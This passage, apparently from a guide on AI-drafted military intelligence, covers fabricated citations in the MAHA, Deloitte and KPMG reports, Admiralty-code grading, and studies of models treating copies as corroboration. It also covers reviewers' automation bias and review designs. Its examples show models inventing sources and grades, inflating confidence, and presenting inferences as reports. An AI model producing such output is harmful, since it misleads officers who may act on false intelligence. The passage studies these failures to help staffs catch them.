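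Journalists and academics have in effect applied the four questions by hand to three prominent documents. In May 2025 the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page review of its system for enforcing welfare conditions, written by the consultancy Deloitte. KPMG, another consultancy, published a report on how companies use AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in 2026.

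Seven of the sources in the American report do not appear to exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*. Its reporters searched the journals' contents pages and asked the supposed authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told them she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name. When they searched Google for the exact title of a paper on asthma drugs, the only result was the commission's own report. If a staff lets its checker search the staff's finished products, the checker could likewise find a false citation only in the product that cites it and take that as proof that the source exists.

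In the Deloitte case, a journalist's enquiry listed two books, with page numbers, that their supposed author, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed did not exist. The enquiry is in Department of Employment and Workplace Relations correspondence released under Australia's freedom of information law. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher, had noticed one of the false books because its title lay outside Crawford's field. Few reviewers know a subject well enough to do that, but a library catalogue would have exposed both books in minutes, and a text search of the judgment would have exposed the invented court quotation.

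If reviewers check only that sources exist, a document can look sound when it is not. After the first NOTUS story, officials changed at least 18 citations in the American report and replaced the seven missing sources. Some of the replacements did not support the claims they were cited for. NOTUS reports that one new reference, for a claim about treating children's mental health, was a study of adults by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said it could not be used that way. Officials replaced the asthma paper with a real study by its supposed author, Harold Farber, who had already warned that his data from one Texas programme did not describe the whole country.

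KPMG's report shows that a correct reference is little evidence that the source supports the claim. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had altered details, mostly paraphrased titles, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims.

| | Supports | Partly supports | Does not support |
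|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citation (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered citation (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the altered ones did. The numbers are small, and GPTZero made the judgements while promoting its own checker. But The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* adds that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that the descriptions of their AI were wrong.

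A keyword search would probably have missed one of the unsupported claims. KPMG cited a Microsoft article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article are human employees. Checking dates would have caught others. The report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway used AI agents, years before anyone sold them, and gave user numbers for the medical booking service Doctolib that GPTZero thinks came from 2022.

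The evidence that AI caused the errors is strongest for Deloitte. The firm wrote to Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case for formatting, and that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, while the firm stood by its findings. In the American report, some links contained a marker indicating the use of OpenAI's tools, according to Daily Intake (2025), which cites a Washington Post article. The marker suggests that somebody used a chatbot to find sources, but does not show that the chatbot invented the seven. For KPMG, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

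Deloitte's staff seem to have seen those uses as clerical. The analyst behind the Chinese ship report also used AI for formatting. A staff therefore has to run the four questions on the final text, once no model will change it further, and check the source list again if a model does reformat it later.

The Pentagon now drafts similar documents with AI. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. The article could not establish how anyone reviews the results. At five minutes a claim, a person could check all 200 claims in such a report in about 17 hours, less than a tenth of the time saved. Staff producing a daily intelligence summary don't have time for that. They can check every claim that might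 lead to someone being sent somewhere and leave the rest to software, accepting that it will miss some errors.

### False claims that pass all four questions

A claim can match its cited source but omit relevant information from other sources. The claim of about thirty tanks passes because the test covers only the report cited in the draft. A staff can reduce this risk by also searching for reports that contradict each important claim, although that search can miss some, such as the one about "big metal floats".

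A misleading judgement can also pass this test. If the Chinese ship's manifest listed vacuum pumps, the sentence "The cargo could be used to enrich uranium" would pass with a citation to any engineering handbook, but a hurried reader might act as if it reported a weapons programme.

The version question cannot detect a change that nobody has reported, such as the 41st Tank Battalion leaving its barracks unseen.

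The test also cannot detect an error in the source itself, such as a drone report that mistakes inflatable decoys for tanks. Before KPMG withdrew its report, an analyst could have cited it for the claim that Swiss Federal Railways used AI agents. The citation would have passed because the report existed, contained the words, supported the claim and was the current version. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such errors "secondary hallucinations" because people and AI systems repeat them, relying on the consultancy's reputation.

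## Grading sources and information when a model wrote the draft

A claim can match its citation even if the person behind the cited report has lied to the staff before, so intelligence staffs grade what they receive. NATO and US forces use a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty code, which Britain's naval intelligence division developed during the Second World War. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, based on its record and access. A number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility, meaning how likely the item is to be true, based on corroboration and fit with other information.

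### The letter and the number

The labels below are the US Army's, as Samet (1975) listed them in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. The examples use the invented town of Velna.

| Letter | Source reliability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The headquarters' own survey team, whose reports have never proved wrong |
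| B | Usually reliable | A drone crew that has miscounted vehicles twice in a year |
| C | Fairly reliable | A trader who has been right about several convoys and wrong about others |
| D | Not usually reliable | A smuggler who has been right in one report out of six |
| E | Unreliable | A deserter who has invented every unit he named |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | A resident who calls for the first time |

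| Number | Information credibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A drone and a patrol separately see that the bridge's centre span is down |
| 2 | Probably true | One drone shows tanks in woods where the battalion has camped before |
| 3 | Possibly true | A trader expects a fuel train on Friday, and trains sometimes come then |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | A resident hears that the whole battalion has gone home on leave |
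| 5 | Improbable | A caller says tanks crossed the bridge an hour after the drone filmed the missing span |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | A caller describes a kind of vehicle that no earlier report mentions |

F and 6 are not the lowest grades. A source with no reporting history must get an F, but this does not necessarily make the source untrustworthy, according to the guidance reprinted in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021). A first-time caller can get an F1 if a drone and a patrol confirm the story, and the survey team can get an A5 if its latest report contradicts everything else in the file. These combinations are possible only because officers judge the letter and the number separately. Doctrine calls for that separation and for keeping facts apart from interpretations, according to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in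 Intelligence* (2024).

### What studies of analysts found

In practice, officers tend to treat the two grades as one. Samet, who worked for the US Army's behavioural research institute, tested 37 captains who were about to finish the career course for intelligence officers. About three quarters of them assumed that a report with a high letter would also have a high number. When they estimated how likely a report was to be true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. Each captain gave fairly consistent probabilities for the grades, but the captains differed widely, so a C3 could mean different things to different officers. Samet had also excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent, which probably makes the scales look better in the published results than they were.

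Samet summarises a 1960s Army field exercise that shows the same habit. Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Laziness or uncertainty probably explains some of those B2s, because a follow-up study found that student officers disagreed with their school's answer on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. But most of the reports may have deserved a B2, which means that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true.

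Later research has found similar results. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which analysts rated the accuracy of the same graded items twice. They were less consistent for mixed pairs such as A5 or E1 than for matching pairs such as A1 or E5. In Kelly and colleagues' own experiment, only 62% of the 74 Canadian and British analysts said they were familiar with the two scales.

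Samet suggested replacing both grades with one probability. That would remove the confusion, but the staff could no longer tell whether the doubt concerns the informant or the story, and so whether to look for another informant or send a drone to check the story.

### Which grade a model's claim should carry

A language model that drafts from reports is not a source, because it has not been to Velna and has no informants there. A staff could measure how often the model copies reports correctly, but that would not help anyone judge whether the resident saw thirty tanks.

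The grade belongs to the report that the model drew on. If a sentence in the draft restates one report, it carries that report's grade. If it combines several reports into a conclusion, it is a judgement, and the analyst should express doubt about it in words such as "likely". The underlying reports keep their own grades. If no report supports the sentence, it has no grade, and the analyst should remove it from the draft.

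Marking an unsupported sentence F6 because nobody can judge it would be a mistake. An F6 means that somebody reported the item and that the staff knows nothing about the person or the subject. Nobody reported the invented 9th Bridging Regiment, so an F6 would falsely imply that it had a source.

Some AI tools should have their own reliability record. A program that counts vehicles in satellite images works more like a sensor, because it takes in new evidence and the staff can compare its counts with what patrols later find. The record would cover only that task, since counting trucks well isn't evidence that a program can write reliable intelligence estimates.

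### Inventing, dropping and averaging grades

If the command's template has a space for a grade, a model may fill it whether or not the report carried one. A model trained on old reports would probably choose B2 most often, because officers write it most often, so the invented grade would look normal to reviewers. The best protection, which also works for coordinates, is to have software copy the grade from the database by report number so that the model never writes it.

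A model that drops a grade can turn "A resident estimated thirty tanks (F3)" into "There are thirty tanks", and the reader can no longer see that the figure came from a first-time caller. The clinical summaries that Du and colleagues tested often lost words such as "possible", and a short code in brackets is at least as easy to lose. Software can catch missing grades by listing every factual sentence that lacks one.

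When two reports disagree, a model may average them. If the drone counted twelve tanks (B2) and the resident estimated thirty (F3), a model asked for one line might write "about twenty tanks (C3)". Neither source reported twenty tanks, and neither was graded C, "fairly reliable". The grades also can't be meaningfully averaged, because F is not a step below E and the other steps are not equal. In a 1967 study that Samet describes, people placed as much confidence in an A source as in a C, a D and an E source put together. Each count should keep its own grade.

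### One origin, several documents

The fourth failure is false corroboration, in which a reader counts several documents with one origin as independent support. Human analysts have long had this problem. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Defense Department sent out nearly 100 reports on mobile biological weapons facilities from a single informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. Anyone who counted reports instead of informants would have wrongly concluded that the evidence was overwhelming.

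Language models can make the same mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented news outlets that repeated each claim. The models had no other knowledge of the claims and almost never accepted one without a report. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

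| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted a claim far more often after three copies of a report than after one, and a note that the copies came from one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but then also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the reports as one. All four models are old or small, so the exact rates probably do not apply to current systems.

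The last column is the most worrying for a staff, because agencies usually rewrite each other's reporting instead of copying it. Rewriting also defeats the usual software for finding copies. Metales and colleagues built a text-matching program that linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. It linked none of the 200 articles that each of three models had rewritten.

A second program compared the names, numbers and dates in two reports, on the assumption that an independent reporter usually adds new ones. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But when journalists had worked from the same wire story or press release, it detected the common origin in only 17% of cases, because the journalists had added their own details. Analysts who write up a shared intercept probably do the same, so software would miss many of the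 shared origins that matter most to a staff.

Removing copies before the model reads the file works better than asking the model to discount them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and used both programs to pass only one report from each group of copies to phi4. The model's acceptance of the false claims fell from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Nothing they tried worked when two outlets made the same false claim without copying each other.

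Inflatable decoys at Velna could have a similar effect. If a drone crew and a patrol each reported them as tanks, an officer following the scale would grade the information 1.

### How much a second agency's agreement is worth

Documents with a common origin can still contain some independent information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite an established formula for this. If *k* reports have equally large, normally distributed errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

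$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated and three reports count as three. At ρ = 1 they always make the same error and count as one.

The formula also applies, at least roughly, to agencies that use the same model. Suppose three agencies each give the model the intercepted request for fuel and ask where the 41st Tank Battalion is. Each time, the model connects the request to the tanks in the woods, and all three agencies publish estimates that place the battalion there. The agreement looks independent because the analysts never spoke to one another. But if the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent estimates. Ten would be equivalent to 1.22, and the figure could not exceed 1.25 however many agencies agreed. The 0.8 is illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement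 for real agencies.

Switching one agency to another company's model would help only partly, because Elliot Kim and colleagues found that models share mistakes. Agreement among the agencies is stronger evidence if one agency's linguist worked from the recording and reached a conclusion before seeing any model's answer. Each estimate should also name the model used, so a reader who sees the same name three times knows to go back to the intercept.

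Telling a model to "count each source once" can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues gave four current models six reports from two sources and told them how closely the errors within each source were related, so each case had an exact right answer. When the three reports from one source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and this worsened answers that had been almost exact without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better with the instruction when the reports were pure copies and worse when they were independent.

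A staff would face the same problem with three patrols from one battalion. If the patrols looked at the bridge on three different days, counting them once would throw away two observations. Unlike the researchers, the staff cannot tell the model exactly how closely the errors are related, but it can remove known copies and describe any other overlap in words, such as "both drones flew in the same fog". The model may not use that description properly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from one clinical trial, even though they could recognise the common trial.

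### Models that assign the grades

No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a model's A-to-F and 1-to-6 grades with those of trained officers. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that more than twenty papers called hallucination the main threat to reliability, but only one had measured it in a system built for open-source intelligence. That system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 4% hallucination rate. It searched a private, curated collection, so the rate would probably be higher in a messier file. The test did not cover grading.

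The closest evidence concerns news publishers. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta by having them rate news outlets. The larger models more often declined to give a rating because they lacked information, while the smaller ones were more likely to make one up. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the models' agreement with each other averaged 0.79, but their agreement with human experts was only 0.50. An officer who asked three models to grade a source could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy.

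*Evaluation of reliability criteria for news publishers with large language models* (Pratelli, Bianchi et al., 2025) reports better results on a narrower task. The model helped settle disagreements among human experts, especially over whether a publisher negatively targeted people. A model may be more useful for giving a third opinion on a precise question than for judging a whole source.

Language models are still unreliable even at finding the sources in a text. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested 13 models from late 2025 on 43 news articles in which trained students had marked 645 source attributions. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% accuracy at identifying them.

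An informant is harder for a model to grade than a newspaper, because the model's training text contains nothing about a trader near Velna. The letter, which grades his reliability, depends on his file. If the file holds twelve earlier reports, ordinary software can count how many proved true, and an officer can choose the letter from that count. For the number, which grades the credibility of the information, a model can help by searching for other reports on the same subject and listing them with their origins. An officer should then decide whether any of them confirms the item.

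### What the American rules require

Three documents from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, cover most of this subject. None of the requirements described here depends on the letter and number grades. The two directives call for descriptions in words, so a command that uses both grades and descriptions has to keep them consistent.

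Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including factors such as the source's access and motives, the age of the information, and possible deception. Analysts must separate reported information from judgements and use words of likelihood with fixed meanings, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 20% to 45% for "unlikely". They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model can easily break this rule with a line such as "We assess with high confidence that the ship is likely carrying weapons parts", because the phrasing sounds professional, but a word search would find it.

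ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires each endnote to name the originator and the date and give an identifier that leads to the document. Two of its other provisions bear on models. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form, which would expose many cases of false corroboration. They must also take the description of an intelligence source from the source document, and must note and explain any substantial change to it. If a model turns "a first-time caller" into "a local source with good access", the product violates that provision unless somebody notices and explains the change. The directive also encourages a summary statement that identifies which sources corroborate or contradict each other.

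Standard 206-01 adds rules for open-source and commercial information and covers how intelligence officers cite generative AI. ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a nonpublic 2017 version, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence methods, explains that a citation must let the reader judge what the tool contributed, and that the answer can change with the model version, the prompt and the settings. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should name the original owner and any changes made to the data.

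Pangea Research concludes that the standard treats AI tools as sources, using their training data to assess access and their accuracy rate to assess reliability. This suits a program that identifies vehicles in images, but for a drafted summary it could lead a reader to accept "according to the model" in place of a report number. An analyst can satisfy the standard and avoid that risk by citing the report for the claim and the tool for the wording.

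A later directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also covers classified material. It keeps staff accountable for analysis they produce with AI and requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless secrecy prevents it. It exempts most lawful uses of free public chatbots. The directive builds on National Security Memorandum 25, which the administration has since revoked, so some of the directive's provisions may no longer have much force.

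These rules have gaps that matter to a military staff. They bind the intelligence agencies but may not cover a planning section that writes an order. Directive 206 covers only the kinds of product that each agency lists. In a crisis, it also lets an agency release a product without full sourcing and take up to 30 days to reissue it with the sources, long after a boarding party would have acted on the Chinese ship report.

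### A cargo report before and after a rewrite

Suppose a staff holds one report about an invented freighter, the *Halvard*:

> **Report 17, 4 May, graded C3.** A port worker saw crates labelled "pumps" go aboard the *Halvard*. He has been right about some earlier sailings and wrong about others. The port ships pumps most months, and nobody else has reported this load.

On 5 May an allied headquarters includes the item in its own summary, in different words and without mentioning the port worker. The staff gives both documents to a model and asks for one line with a grade. The model writes:

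> Two reliable sources confirm that the *Halvard* is carrying vacuum pumps for uranium enrichment (B1).

| Element | Report 17 | The model's line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | One port worker | Two reliable sources | The allied summary only repeats Report 17 |
| Letter | C | B | The model graded the allied headquarters instead of the port worker |
| Number | 3 | 1 | The model counted a repetition as confirmation |
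| Cargo | Crates labelled "pumps" | Vacuum pumps | No report gives the type |
| Purpose | None | Uranium enrichment | The model presented an inference as reporting |

The change from 3 to 1 probably does more harm than the change from C to B, because Samet's captains relied mostly on the number. A corrected entry would keep the reported facts, the judgement and the use of the tool apart:

> **Reported.** On 4 May a port worker saw crates labelled "pumps" go aboard the *Halvard* (Report 17, C3). An allied summary of 5 May repeats this report but does not corroborate it. The reports searched do not give the type of pump or the buyer. **Judgement.** The reporting is too thin to judge what the pumps are for. **Drafting.** A language model (name and version) condensed both documents on 6 May. The duty analyst compared each line of the draft with the originals.

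Software could catch the B1 by comparing it with the C3 stored beside Report 17, if the model cited Report 17. If the model cited the allied summary instead, the staff would have to ask the ally where the item came from. The ally may refuse in order to protect the informant. The analyst should then leave the credibility rating at 3 and write that the two documents may have the same origin.

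## Why reviewers accept plausible fabrications, and how to arrange the review

The *Halvard* entry was corrected because a duty analyst compared each line of the draft with the originals. Software can flag doubtful lines, but a person still has to decide whether to believe them. Psychologists have found that people decide partly by how easily a statement reads, how well it fits what they already think, and whether a machine recommended it. The first two are poor guides to truth, and the third is only as good as the machine's track record.

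### Statements that read easily

People tend to mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read or understand a statement, for a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed volunteers statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the background and some in colours that were harder to read. The volunteers judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others about as often as chance.

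Repetition has a similar effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of the 20 statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about level.

A half-point shift on that scale could lead an analyst to accept a doubtful claim, though not an absurd one. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt Scots wear, seem truer even to students who knew the right answer.

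A false line in a staff product has both advantages. It reads as smoothly as the true lines around it, and a reviewer may see it in the opening summary, the main text and the briefing slide. Deborah Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The trivia experiments make this plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is on a trained analyst. In August 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?* still described the persuasiveness of fluent hallucinations as untested.

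### Claims that fit the picture

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, believe and remember evidence that supports what one already thinks. Martin Tolcott and colleagues (1989) tested it on Army intelligence analysts. The analysts studied a battlefield scenario, judged what the enemy was most likely to do, and then received further reports. Their confidence in the first judgement started high and tended to rise as reports arrived, whatever that judgement was. They gave supporting reports more weight than contradictory ones, which they tended to explain away as enemy deception, an explanation that is always available because enemies do deceive.

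Expectations can also change how experts judge physical evidence. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years before. The researchers told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombings case. Three of the five now said the prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide. The sample is tiny, but the study compared each examiner's judgement with their own earlier judgement of the same prints.

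An officer's expectations can also shape the evidence a language model provides. An officer who asks "What shows that the enemy will cross at Velna?" is likely to get a paragraph of reasons. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which search tools built on language models amplified users' existing views more than ordinary web search did, even when the tool's answers were neutral. Giving people a tool that argued the opposite did little to help. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a February 2026 Princeton paper with a similar conclusion. In that study, a popular chatbot's default replies worked like confirming evidence, making people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

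### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission).

Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave some students in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

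In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the same question using a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times, and then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a teammate said to be an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer that was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their own answer.

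People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch after its advice, at 29%, compared with 19% of the least familiar and 22% of the most familiar. People who had done well in the practice rounds also switched less. These figures include switches after both right and wrong advice, so they measure willingness to follow AI and do not by themselves show how often it misled people.

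A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier data. On the easier aircraft, where people could work out the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, so the rates when it was wrong are roughly double, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in the paper's adjusted estimates.

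The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The public's answers date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and identifying an aircraft by its tail is a very different task from reviewing an estimate.

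Both experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Someone reviewing a draft usually sees the machine's answer first, so the rates in a headquarters may be higher. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms that came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 80% and 20%.

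The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists, found that earlier research was divided on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

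A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As models improve, reviewers will find fewer errors in the output and have less reason to keep looking for the rest.

### Citations, explanations and confident wording

Language models explain themselves and cite sources, which older decision aids seldom did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps. They had 308 Americans answer hard factual questions with an invented assistant called Theta. They prepared its replies in advance and made half of its answers wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

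| What Theta supplied | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 and for right ones at 5.52, so their ratings did not distinguish good reasoning from bad.

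Some explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Such contradictions lowered agreement with the wrong answer only from 83% to 70%.

Sources helped more, though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong but supplied sources, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, and people who opened none were right 24% of the time. Those who opened a source may simply have been more careful. They were still wrong nearly two thirds of the time with sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and a fabricated claim would not come with sources that helpful.

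In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of having a citation from the effect of checking it. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers had links to relevant pages, and others had links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

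People checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation. An officer who sees "(resident, 2 March)" after a claim but doesn't check it will probably trust the claim more than one with no source, even if no such report exists.

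Wording also affects trust. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional search assistant. People agreed with it less, and gave more correct answers, when its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrasing such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Staff writing nearly always uses the impersonal form.

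Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations increase people's confidence even when the answers are no better. Nicholas Clark, a retired colonel and former special operations intelligence officer, points out in CTC Sentinel (2025) that a chatbot completing a well-known phrase doesn't show that its confidence is far higher for the next word than for the next ten.

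### Why a fabrication suits the reader

Suppose that on 10 April the staff watching Velna knows that the bridge is down and expects the tanks in the woods to cross the river anyway, but doesn't know how. The draft contains an invented claim that the 9th Bridging Regiment has reached the town. The claim is written in correct staff prose with a citation, explains how the tanks would cross, and comes from a system that has been right all week.

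The fabrication fits the officer's expectations because the model continues a prompt that contains the officer's question and the reports on which those expectations rest. If the reports describe a broken bridge and waiting tanks, the model may add engineers, because military writing often mentions them in that situation. A dishonest informant would have to guess what the staff hoped to hear, but the model's prompt already includes the staff's question.

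True reports often fit less well than fabricated ones. The drone and resident reports give different numbers of tanks, and the resident's remark about metal floats is odd. A reviewer who looks for things that seem wrong will probably spend their time on those lines and accept the fabricated regiment. The false cargo report and the police force's invented football match both fit what readers had reason to expect.

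### Reviewers who distrust the machine too much

Rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the same tendency in a calmer setting, where ordinary people making forecasts gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals working on national security for the US government gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

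The cadet study's evidence of distrust is weaker than it seems. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but it counts advice as followed only when the participant switched to it. Its 516 cadet trials are about as many as 236 cadets would produce over all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no answer to change. The true rejection rate is probably much lower.

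Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and the gains in tasks that involved creating something. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. This suggests that a reviewer adds most by bringing knowledge the model lacks, such as the fact that Velna's fuel arrives every Tuesday.

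Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants a set of realistic tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results than those without it. The researchers also designed one task that the model would probably get wrong, because the answer depended on details in interview notes. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. A current model would fail on different tasks than a 2023 model, but the consultants had no reliable way of knowing which kind of task they had.

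A staff needs a review that makes reviewers look at the evidence, because telling them to be suspicious would lead them to reject true statements as well.

### Reading the sources before the draft

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. In the best-known experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about food with an AI's help. Designs that forced people to think first, for example by withholding the advice until they had answered, reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, so a staff that lets reviewers choose their own screen layout will probably lose the benefit.

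Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's also has a drawback. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer over the task, which is encouraging for a busy headquarters.

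A staff reviewer could open the cited report and note in a few words what it says about the subject before seeing the draft's sentence. For the tanks, the note might read "about thirty, resident's estimate, may be leaving". If the draft had dropped the "may be", the omission would then stand out. For the 9th Bridging Regiment, there would be no report to open, and the review would stop there.

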